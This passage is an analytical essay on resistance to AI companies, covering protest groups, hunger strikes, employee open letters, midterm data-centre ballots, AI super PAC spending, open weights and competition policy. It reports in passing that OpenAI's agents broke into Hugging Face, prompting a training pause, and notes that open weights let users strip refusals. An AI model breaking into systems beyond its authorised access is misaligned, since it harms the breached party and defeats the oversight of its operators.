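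People who reject the claim that AI is inevitable often look back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. Many Luddites were skilled machine operators, though their opponents remember them as enemies of technology. They objected to employers who used particular machines to cut wages, and a letter of 1812 called on Parliament to put down machinery "hurtful to Commonality". *The AI Resist List* makes a similar distinction. It compares AI to transport, a category that includes both bicycles and rockets. It opposes the large generative systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and calls the companies that make them "empires". According to O'Sullivan, technology leaders mean "you can't stop us" when they say nobody can stop progress.

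The Luddites show that people can reject one technology without rejecting all of them, but their campaign failed. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the army hunted the Luddites down, and the machines stayed. Opponents of superintelligence also face a problem that the Luddites did not. A country that rejects superintelligence could still end up living under someone else's, so refusal would have to spread to every country able to build it.

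Only the fourth story offers people something to build. O'Sullivan points to the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada and Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori network in New Zealand. Both treat data about a people as a shared resource, so a researcher or company would need the community's consent as well as each individual's. Unions have negotiated rules on software that manages workers and pushed for the right to audit it. Some are starting to build data trusts, which would hold information about workers and let them control how others use it.

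These projects are evidence, as O'Sullivan argues, that AI does not have to lead to superintelligence. But he gives no figures on how many people they serve or how well their systems work, and most of his examples concern rules for data more than AI itself. The projects also offer little protection against domination from outside. A Māori community could fully control its own records and still be dominated by a company with a decisive strategic advantage. O'Sullivan answers that the distribution of technological power is a political choice whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. That is a good argument for starting now, but small local systems would not restrain a superintelligent one.

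There is little research on which messages work. A study by Social Change Lab, which Transformer cited in its report on the march, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. None of the four stories is mainly about weapons. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi described earlier found that people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, but many people worry about catastrophe too. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. These studies compare issues. To compare the stories, researchers would have to show each one to a different random group and see who later joined, donated or voted.

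### Experts and everyone else

Attacks on a technocratic elite can easily become attacks on expertise, which opponents of AI companies need as much as anybody. Sanders relies heavily on experts, and in April 2026 he convened a panel of researchers from the United States and China. Geoffrey Hinton puts the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, and all four panellists agreed that warnings like his were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). But Sanders chose the panel, and its agreement is a poor guide to opinion in a field where researchers disagree about the risk.

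Campaigners sometimes claim more expert agreement than exists. PauseAI said in a press release that most experts put the chance of extinction at between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. The survey did not ask them to assume that anyone had built superintelligence, which may explain some of the gap, but the results hardly suggest a settled view. Opponents can easily criticize a movement that tells people not to defer to experts and then exaggerates what those experts believe.

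O'Sullivan divides the work between experts and citizens. He argues that people do not have to understand how engineers train a model to decide whether the police should use crime-prediction software, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. This works well for predictive policing, where the main question is what kind of society people want, but less well for a dangerous new model. Almost everyone would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe in return for great benefits and reject a one-in-three risk. Much of the argument is about how large the risk is, which a vote cannot settle.

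But the experts have not settled it either, so somebody has to act while they disagree. Juries regularly decide cases in which expert witnesses disagree, and a citizens' assembly could question researchers from the companies as well as their critics. Rancière's equality of intelligence requires no more than this. It gives a bus driver the standing to ask how an estimate was made, who paid for it and who would be harmed if it were wrong, even though she could not have made the estimate herself.

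### What happens when the coalition wins something

If the companies agreed to stop training more powerful models, many of the marchers who feared extinction would be delighted. But the illustrators would still be competing with systems trained on their work, and the existing data centres would still need water. If Parliament instead passed a strict copyright law, the illustrators might leave PauseAI to march alone.

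National political coalitions have the same problem. Barrett (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that Sanders and Bannon, the former Trump adviser, agree that AI is dangerous and that Washington is too slow to restrain it. They agree on very little else. Bannon has long been hostile to China's government, so the treaty with Xi that Sanders wants could easily divide them.

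Frieda Lurken, who co-founded Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners need not choose between present harms and future dangers. A coalition can also work without a shared final goal if its members want the same next step. An audit of AI companies, for example, would be useful to people with very different fears. But the coalition has to be honest about what its members disagree on. By October the organisers of the London march disagreed publicly over tactics. Pull the Plug had taken up direct action, such as disrupting a dinner with a speaker from Nvidia, while Fournes called such methods "extremely counterproductive", according to a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *Pull the plug*. He feared that they would let the companies portray the whole movement as criminals.

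### From elites to conspiracies and threats

Saying that AI companies have too much power is different from saying that they are plotting against humanity. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters in 2025. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that when he stopped, he wrote that a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race was flourishing under the protection of corrupt governments. A conspiracy requires people to agree secretly on a plan, but the AI companies announce most of their plans publicly, and the emails between OpenAI's founders repeatedly show rivals trying to stop one another.

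Critics can reply that powerful people do sometimes make private agreements against the public interest, and that companies like to dismiss every accusation as a conspiracy theory. Evidence separates a sound accusation from a conspiracy theory. Publicly available emails show that Musk and Sutskever agreed privately that OpenAI should share less of its science, whereas a conspiracy theorist treats missing evidence as further proof of the plot. Campaigners who demand openness should also expect questions about their own. The organisers of Pull the Plug told the Guardian that their funder works in the AI industry and wishes to remain anonymous, the kind of arrangement they would condemn in a company.

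Threats are a more serious danger. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and that same month an attacker protesting against planned data centres fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quoted in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), blames people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky for insisting that extinction is imminent. She says this can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Stop AI describes itself as non-violent, but its slogans include "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die", as Techdirt noted, and someone who took that literally might think almost any act was justified.

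Her explanation is plausible for the attack on Altman, though one case is not enough to establish it. It doesn't fit the shooting in Indianapolis, which was about data centres. Fear of extinction is also a poor reason for violence, because attacking one executive wouldn't stop the other companies and would make governments less willing to listen. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in Fortune against confusing violent groups with people who campaign for regulation or a pause.

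Lubrano expects anti-AI violence to grow. He told the Guardian that more people could turn to it if governments kept ignoring demands for accountability and democratic control. If he is right, giving campaigners a lawful way to win would do more to prevent violence than telling them to tone down their rhetoric.

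## Who is organising against the AI companies, and what have they achieved?

Opponents of the AI companies include researchers who fear extinction, novelists who want payment for their books, and Ohio residents who don't want a data centre near their homes. A campaign achieves something if it changes a company's decision, wins a new law or stops a project, but not if it only gains attention. By that test, people with local or financial complaints have done much better than people who want to stop superintelligence.

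### The groups and their demands

| Group | Main worry | Demand | Tactics | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Extinction | A global pause in frontier AI | Lawful marches and lobbying | 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter |
| Stop AI | Extinction | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Blockades and a hunger strike | Attention |
| Stop the AI Race | Extinction | Every company promises to pause if the others do | Marches | A sympathetic remark from one chief executive |
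| Future of Life Institute | Loss of control, freedom or life | A ban until superintelligence is safe and the public wants it | Petitions and publicity | Over 100,000 signatures |
| Data-centre campaigns | Electricity bills, water, noise and pollution | Local bans and limits | Petitions and ballots | Dozens of local restrictions |
| Unions and artists | Lost work and unpaid use of their work | Pay, consent and limits on AI at work | Strikes and lawsuits | Contracts and a $1.5 billion settlement |

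The three protest groups differ mainly in tactics. PauseAI, which helped organise the London march of February 2026, stays within the law and relies largely on volunteers. In August 2025 it persuaded 60 British parliamentarians to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking its public promises on safety. Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly do the same, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

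The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has far more money. In 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth about $665 million at the time. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement mentioned lost freedom and economic obsolescence as well as extinction, so people with different fears could sign it.

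Collecting signatures has not been enough to halt AI development. The institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause attracted more than 30,000 signatures, but AI companies carried on (The Guardian, 2023). Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" between the companies. No country with a leading AI developer has adopted the ban proposed in 2025.

Unionised Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. They had leverage because the studios needed scripts, and people would lose that leverage if machines could do their jobs. Book authors went to court instead, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That was a large sum for authors, but Anthropic now takes in that much in about eight days. The judge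 had also ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors won compensation for piracy without gaining a right to keep their work out of AI.

None of these groups was founded mainly to stop a few people from controlling AI, and their remedies may or may not reduce that danger. A pause would leave today's models and chips with the companies that already own them, and a union contract protects workers only while their employer wants to employ them.

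### Hunger strikes and marches

Two hunger strikes took place in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters, and the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office. Neither company stopped developing AI. The following January, when a Bloomberg journalist asked about a collective pause, DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis said "I think so". Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi leads, cites this remark on its website, but Hassabis has not made the formal promise that the group wants.

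Trazzi then turned to marches in San Francisco.

| Date in 2026 | Where protesters went | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200, by Trazzi's count |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | From just over 200 to about 400 |
| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall | About two dozen, or "dozens" |

Trazzi called the March protest the biggest over AI safety in American history. The low figure for July comes from the San Francisco Chronicle, as cited in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, and the high figure comes from Financial Express. Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, said only that there were "hundreds". Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people in September.

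The September crowd was not the largest, even though the public knew by then that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The September march was on a Thursday and the July one on a Saturday, which may have affected turnout. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported that protesters urged the mayor to declare a local state of emergency over AI and called on staff at both companies to resign.

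Research on protest suggests that such small numbers are a handicap. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later observed that hardly any campaigns had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at their peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, or 30,000 times the highest estimate for the July march. But these campaigns were trying to overthrow governments or expel occupiers, and a campaign for a new law may need far fewer people.

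A study of the Tea Party, the conservative American movement, is a closer match. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where it rained on the day of the movement's first big rallies in 2009 with similar places that stayed dry. The dry places had larger rallies, and Republicans won more votes there in the 2010 elections. Incumbents also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. Since the weather was down to chance, the protests probably caused much of the difference. But the Tea Party held rallies in hundreds of towns and had a major party ready to take up its demands, whereas the AI marches have mostly taken place outside offices in two cities.

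The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones increased support for the Democrats, while violent ones pushed white voters towards the Republicans. This supports PauseAI's insistence on staying within the law, but it is less relevant to hunger strikes and blocked doorways, which hurt nobody.

### Dissent inside the companies

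On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve too quickly for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this work, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

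The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of 1,134 signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose essay on the "intelligence curse" appeared earlier, signed as employees of the AI company Thinking Machines. The number of signatories soon reached 1,224. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, relays an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

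The signatories were unusually senior for a protest, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that "They could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Other critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

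The signatories' answer was that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Anyone who accepts this has good reason to ask a government for help, since a company could then check that its competitors had slowed down too. Stop the AI Race's demand depends on the same kind of checking, because a promise to pause if everyone else does means little when nobody can tell whether they have. So the letter could help the protesters, although it commits no one to the pause they want. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the signatories were understating a danger that could kill everyone.

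Signing the letter was hardly resistance for employees whose companies publicly supported what it asked for. It was closer to dissent at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg complained on the same day that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Across all the companies, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may have feared for their careers, even where their chief executives agreed with them.

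Employees have challenged their employers more directly on other subjects. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff called for limits on military AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In a letter reproduced as AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, Amazon workers accused the company of forcing them to use AI while investing in a future where they would be easier to discard. They also objected to the effects on the climate and to building AI so aggressively while authoritarianism was growing.

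In the clearest case of employees changing a decision, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give a second $25 million to a political group that opposes strict AI rules. He did so after what NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* calls massive pushback from OpenAI's staff. Years of petitions had not led OpenAI to pause training, but an accident did that summer. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause some of its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

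### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, towns and counties in ten states voted on data centres. Trackers counted between 41 and about 46 measures, and most reports said the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* explains that voters there only rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that one tracker's early count was slightly better for the industry, with 11 of 13 measures to permit data centres heading for defeat.

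Ohio held about half of the votes on data centres. Urbana and Hubbard banned them outright, with 76% and 77% in favour, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Kansas, one measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse (The New Republic, 2026, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*).

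Most of these voters were worried about what a data centre would do to their area. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in Florida, said that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he met them on their doorsteps. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the movement largely to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. These groups wanted a say in whether such facilities should exist in their neighbourhoods, which is partly a demand about power. Citizens, rather than elected officials, began more than half of the November measures. They had little money, and a campaign group, Data Center Resistance, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1.

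These campaigns have changed local laws but have delayed little construction. Tom's Hardware reports over 300 local bans across the country, but says they have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts of new capacity by 2027. This comparison probably understates the bans' effect, because it leaves out projects that companies never proposed because they expected opposition, and the November measures are too recent to have had much effect.

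Developers can also get around local limits by building smaller sites or moving elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic are now looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the 25-megawatt limit in the four Ohio towns. A company refused permission in one town can try another. That may satisfy opponents who wanted lower bills or a quiet street, but those who fear extinction gain nothing unless the total amount of computing falls. If local bans made it harder for newcomers to build, they could even help the largest companies, which already own many data centres.

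### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in these elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and much of its backing comes from Anthropic and its founders.

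The two networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Federal Election Commission filings cited in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Over the whole campaign, Public First says it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The tracker Tech Influence Watch counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 congressional seats, so the totals depend on what is included. Leading the Future's main committee told the commission it raised $50.3 million in 2025, although the network claimed $125 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The network also has a nonprofit arm that does not have to disclose its donors.

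Public First is a strange opponent of the AI industry because some of its support comes from that industry. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money was not spent on elections. One AI company was therefore helping voters who wanted stricter rules against the president and investors of another. Anthropic may well believe in those rules, but it would also benefit if members of Congress were grateful to it. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent smaller sums against candidates whom the industry supported.

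The table lists some races in which AI money or data centres played a large part. The figures come mainly from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

| Race | AI money or issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, Public First about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
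| North Carolina House primary | Public First spent over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Montana | Leading the Future's Republican arm backed Aaron Flint, and Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| California House | Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez | Gomez lost |
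| Ohio Senate | Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" | Brown won |

Bores had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, so his defeat looked like a warning to other politicians, although the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The defeat mobilised advocates of regulation and led to the staff revolt against Brockman's donation. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

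Win rates are a poor measure of either network's influence. Congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided when NDTV Profit reported, while Public First's won 10 of 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, and some may not support its aims. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

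The Democrats' victories are just as hard to attribute to opposition to AI. They won at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 in the Senate, in an election that went badly for Republicans nearly everywhere. In Texas, Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans, who lost nearly every statewide race. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who favours regulation, still ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash. Local ballot measures are much better evidence, because people voted directly on data centres.

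### What people told pollsters

In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. When asked about "AI and data centers", 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters did not have to choose between AI and other issues, such as food prices, so this result is compatible with Wiblin's lower ranking. The question also combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about her electricity bill and one afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

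Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on new data centres. When Ohio Northern University asked about building them in people's own communities, 55% were opposed, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Nationally, 75% told Heatmap in August that they opposed data centres in their communities, while six in ten told Pew they would not be comfortable with a new one in their area.

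Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This matches a 2025 Gallup survey that asked people to choose between keeping rules on safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Respondents did not have to say which rules they wanted or how long a delay they would accept. A poll for the Future of Life Institute in the same year found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. This question was likely to produce a large majority because few people would want unsafe AI.

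Many respondents to Pew's question about AI in daily life, cited earlier, chose the option of being equally concerned and excited. The polls give politicians good reason to think that regulation would be popular, but they are weaker evidence that voters would accept an indefinite ban, or remember in two years which of their representatives had opposed one.

### Wang's warning and the next Congress

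Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences. He warned that AI might soon automate its own development and that people could lose control of it. Part of his evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have found with Claude. The proof was still unverified, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang had given a warning before, in the proposal for deterrence by sabotage that he co-wrote, described earlier.

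Wang called it lazy to think of superintelligence as inevitable, and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Many protesters would agree with both statements, but he did not ask anyone to stop him. In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that leadership mattered more than ever and praised his and Zuckerberg's work on safety, which included delaying a model for months. This resembles O'Sullivan's portrait of the executive as guardian.

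In response, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and Bernie Sanders again cited Hinton's warning about extinction. Neither statement changed the law, and Wang's post had gained only attention when Common Dreams reported on it.

Supporters of regulation will have more votes in the new Congress, but possibly not enough. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get them because several Republican senators favour action. President Trump could still veto it. Overriding him would take all 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans in the Senate, and all 250 Democrats and 40 Republicans in the House. Ansari said that Congress could not wait until 2027, but the new members do not take their seats until January. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows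 as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that the current Congress returned from its summer recess with little agreement on whether to intervene.

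## Would spreading AI more widely prevent domination?

Most campaigns in the previous section try to stop something, whether a single data centre or superintelligence itself. Another way to resist a dominant owner of AI is to make sure other people have it too. Developers could publish their models. Governments could break up the largest companies, build public computing centres or buy shares, and engineers could design tools that make people harder to dominate. Each remedy would take away a different part of the owner's advantage, but AI that helps citizens stand up to a government could also help a terrorist.

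### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission. The developer cannot switch that copy off, raise its price or secretly alter it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) describes six levels of release, from systems that nobody outside the company can use to ones whose weights, training data and code are all public. Releasing only the weights is the second most open level. Recipients can study and modify the model, but without the training data it is hard to work out why it behaves as it does.

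In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model called R1, which gave evasive answers to questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within a month the American company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer them and published the result. A customer who rented R1 from DeepSeek could not have retrained it this way. Access to the weights also lets people remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. Solaiman, who worked for Hugging Face, accepts that downloadable models make safety controls easier to disable and misuse harder to trace.

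R1 was free to download, but running the full version required a server that cost a few hundred thousand dollars. People can rent such servers, mostly from the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute. Users of a free model also depend on its developer for the next one, which the developer can choose not to release.

### The same model with a thousand times the compute

Suppose two groups receive the same free model. One can afford to run it 10 times on a problem and the other 10,000 times. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and both groups can recognise a success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

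| Chance of success per attempt | Group with 10 attempts | Group with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 1% |

The free model makes the groups almost equal at easy problems, which probably include most of what people want from AI, such as help understanding a contract or drafting a complaint. At the hardest problems, the larger group is still about a thousand times as likely to succeed. Finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended network may be one of these.

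The larger group can also train a better model. By the rule of thumb in an earlier section, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 15% more computing, so a thousand times the computing would add ln(1,000)/ln(1.15), or about 49 points. That is three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The rule may not hold over such a wide range, but the smaller group would clearly need another gift before long.

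Some inequalities would disappear while both groups used the free model. Neither could cut the other off from it, and both could inspect it for hidden loyalties. But the larger group would keep its money, private data, factories and any weapons. Open weights therefore protect people much better against a company that controls access to AI than against one that has more of it.

### Separating clouds, chips and models

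Competition law could stop the owners of compute from using it against their rivals. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, who used to run the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries that a dominant cloud company could give its own AI better prices or earlier access to chips. If the company could not own both the cloud and the AI, it would have less reason to favour one customer over another.

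Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, published a plan for such a separation on 1 October 2026. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and could not own stakes in one another, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The precedent is the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking after the crash of 1929. Asked two months later about Amazon's cloud business, Jayapal said it would have to choose between the two and sell one, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). The ban on cross-ownership would presumably also make Amazon and Google sell their stakes in Anthropic, though the plan is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

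A split would make the cloud market fairer without making it less concentrated. If Amazon sold its AI models, it would still be the largest cloud company, and the models' new owner would still need to rent computers from a cloud company. A split could even help Nvidia. Google designed its TPUs largely to run its own AI, and they are now Nvidia's strongest competition. If Google could not own models, it might have less reason to keep improving TPUs.

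The US Justice Department is investigating Nvidia, which agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts millions of open models, datasets and applications, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. Officials have asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. They have also looked into whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who bought its other products (Reuters, via Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*). Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to rival chips and clouds, and the investigation may not lead to any action. But if the deal goes through, the company that sells most people the hardware to run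 open models will also own the main library of those models.

European regulators may not get to review the deal. The EU normally examines a merger only if at least two of the companies each have EU turnover above €250 million, and Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year worldwide. Nvidia has gone to court to challenge an earlier EU review of a small purchase, and Bologa expects a ruling in December.

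The EU has moved further on cloud services. In June the European Commission provisionally found that Amazon and Microsoft were "gatekeepers", meaning companies that many businesses must go through to reach their customers. *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules* (Pala, 2026) reports that the Commission said the two appeared to keep much of the growing demand for AI inside their own ecosystems. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported on 30 November that the Commission was about to confirm the gatekeeper finding. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business.

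Once the Commission names them, the companies would have six months to make their services work with competitors' and to stop giving their own products an unfair advantage. The fines so far under the same law have been small for companies of this size. Google's total €890 million, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech*. That is less than two days of Google's planned capital spending for 2026.

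Competition cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024. The department then asked for the sale of Google's Chrome browser. The AI Now Institute welcomed the request, saying it would have been almost inconceivable a few years before. In September 2025 the judge refused, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

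Blocking a merger is quicker than breaking up a company. Nvidia dropped its bid for the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators objected. AI Now counts this as a success because Arm thrived on its own. But the Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating whether Arm uses its control of essential chip designs to gain an advantage in data-centre chips.

Even a competitive AI industry might leave most people with less power. The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, whom Bologa quotes, write that market power in AI does "a double harm" by lowering displaced workers' wages and raising the price of AI. Competition would lower the price, but employers could then afford to replace more people.

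Spreading AI more widely could also make the race more dangerous. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption from competition law so they can slow down together, and the Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since rivals in a cartel also agree to produce less, but a pause for safety would need such an agreement too. Congress could exempt agreements on safety tests and pauses while still forbidding companies from discussing prices or shutting out newcomers.

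### Public and shared ownership

If the main inequality is in compute, governments could buy some for the public. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips that researchers can apply to use. It cost £225 million, about as much as Amazon's capital spending every twelve hours in 2026. Swiss public universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a language model whose weights, data and code are open. Apertus is much less capable than the frontier models, but it means that some people outside the AI companies know how to train a large model, and anyone can check how they did it.

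A public computing centre offers little protection against a government that wants to dominate its own citizens. The head of state might be able to commandeer it in an emergency, and a centre large enough to match Google's would be well worth seizing. Universities or regional governments could own separate centres instead, but each would be weaker.

Cooperatives avoid that problem because their members own them. More than 200 archives, universities and other members own READ-COOP, a European cooperative that runs an AI service for reading old handwriting. A cooperative suits them because they all want the same specialised tool. One would struggle to pay for frontier AI, because investors who put in billions of dollars usually want a large share of the profits or the votes.

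A sovereign fund, which invests a country's money, could afford to buy shares in the AI companies, but owning shares does not necessarily bring much control. Norway's fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, voted in November 2025 against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion, but over 75% of the votes were in favor. When the US government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. At Anthropic, a fund that bought every share on the market still could not outvote the co-founders' special share.

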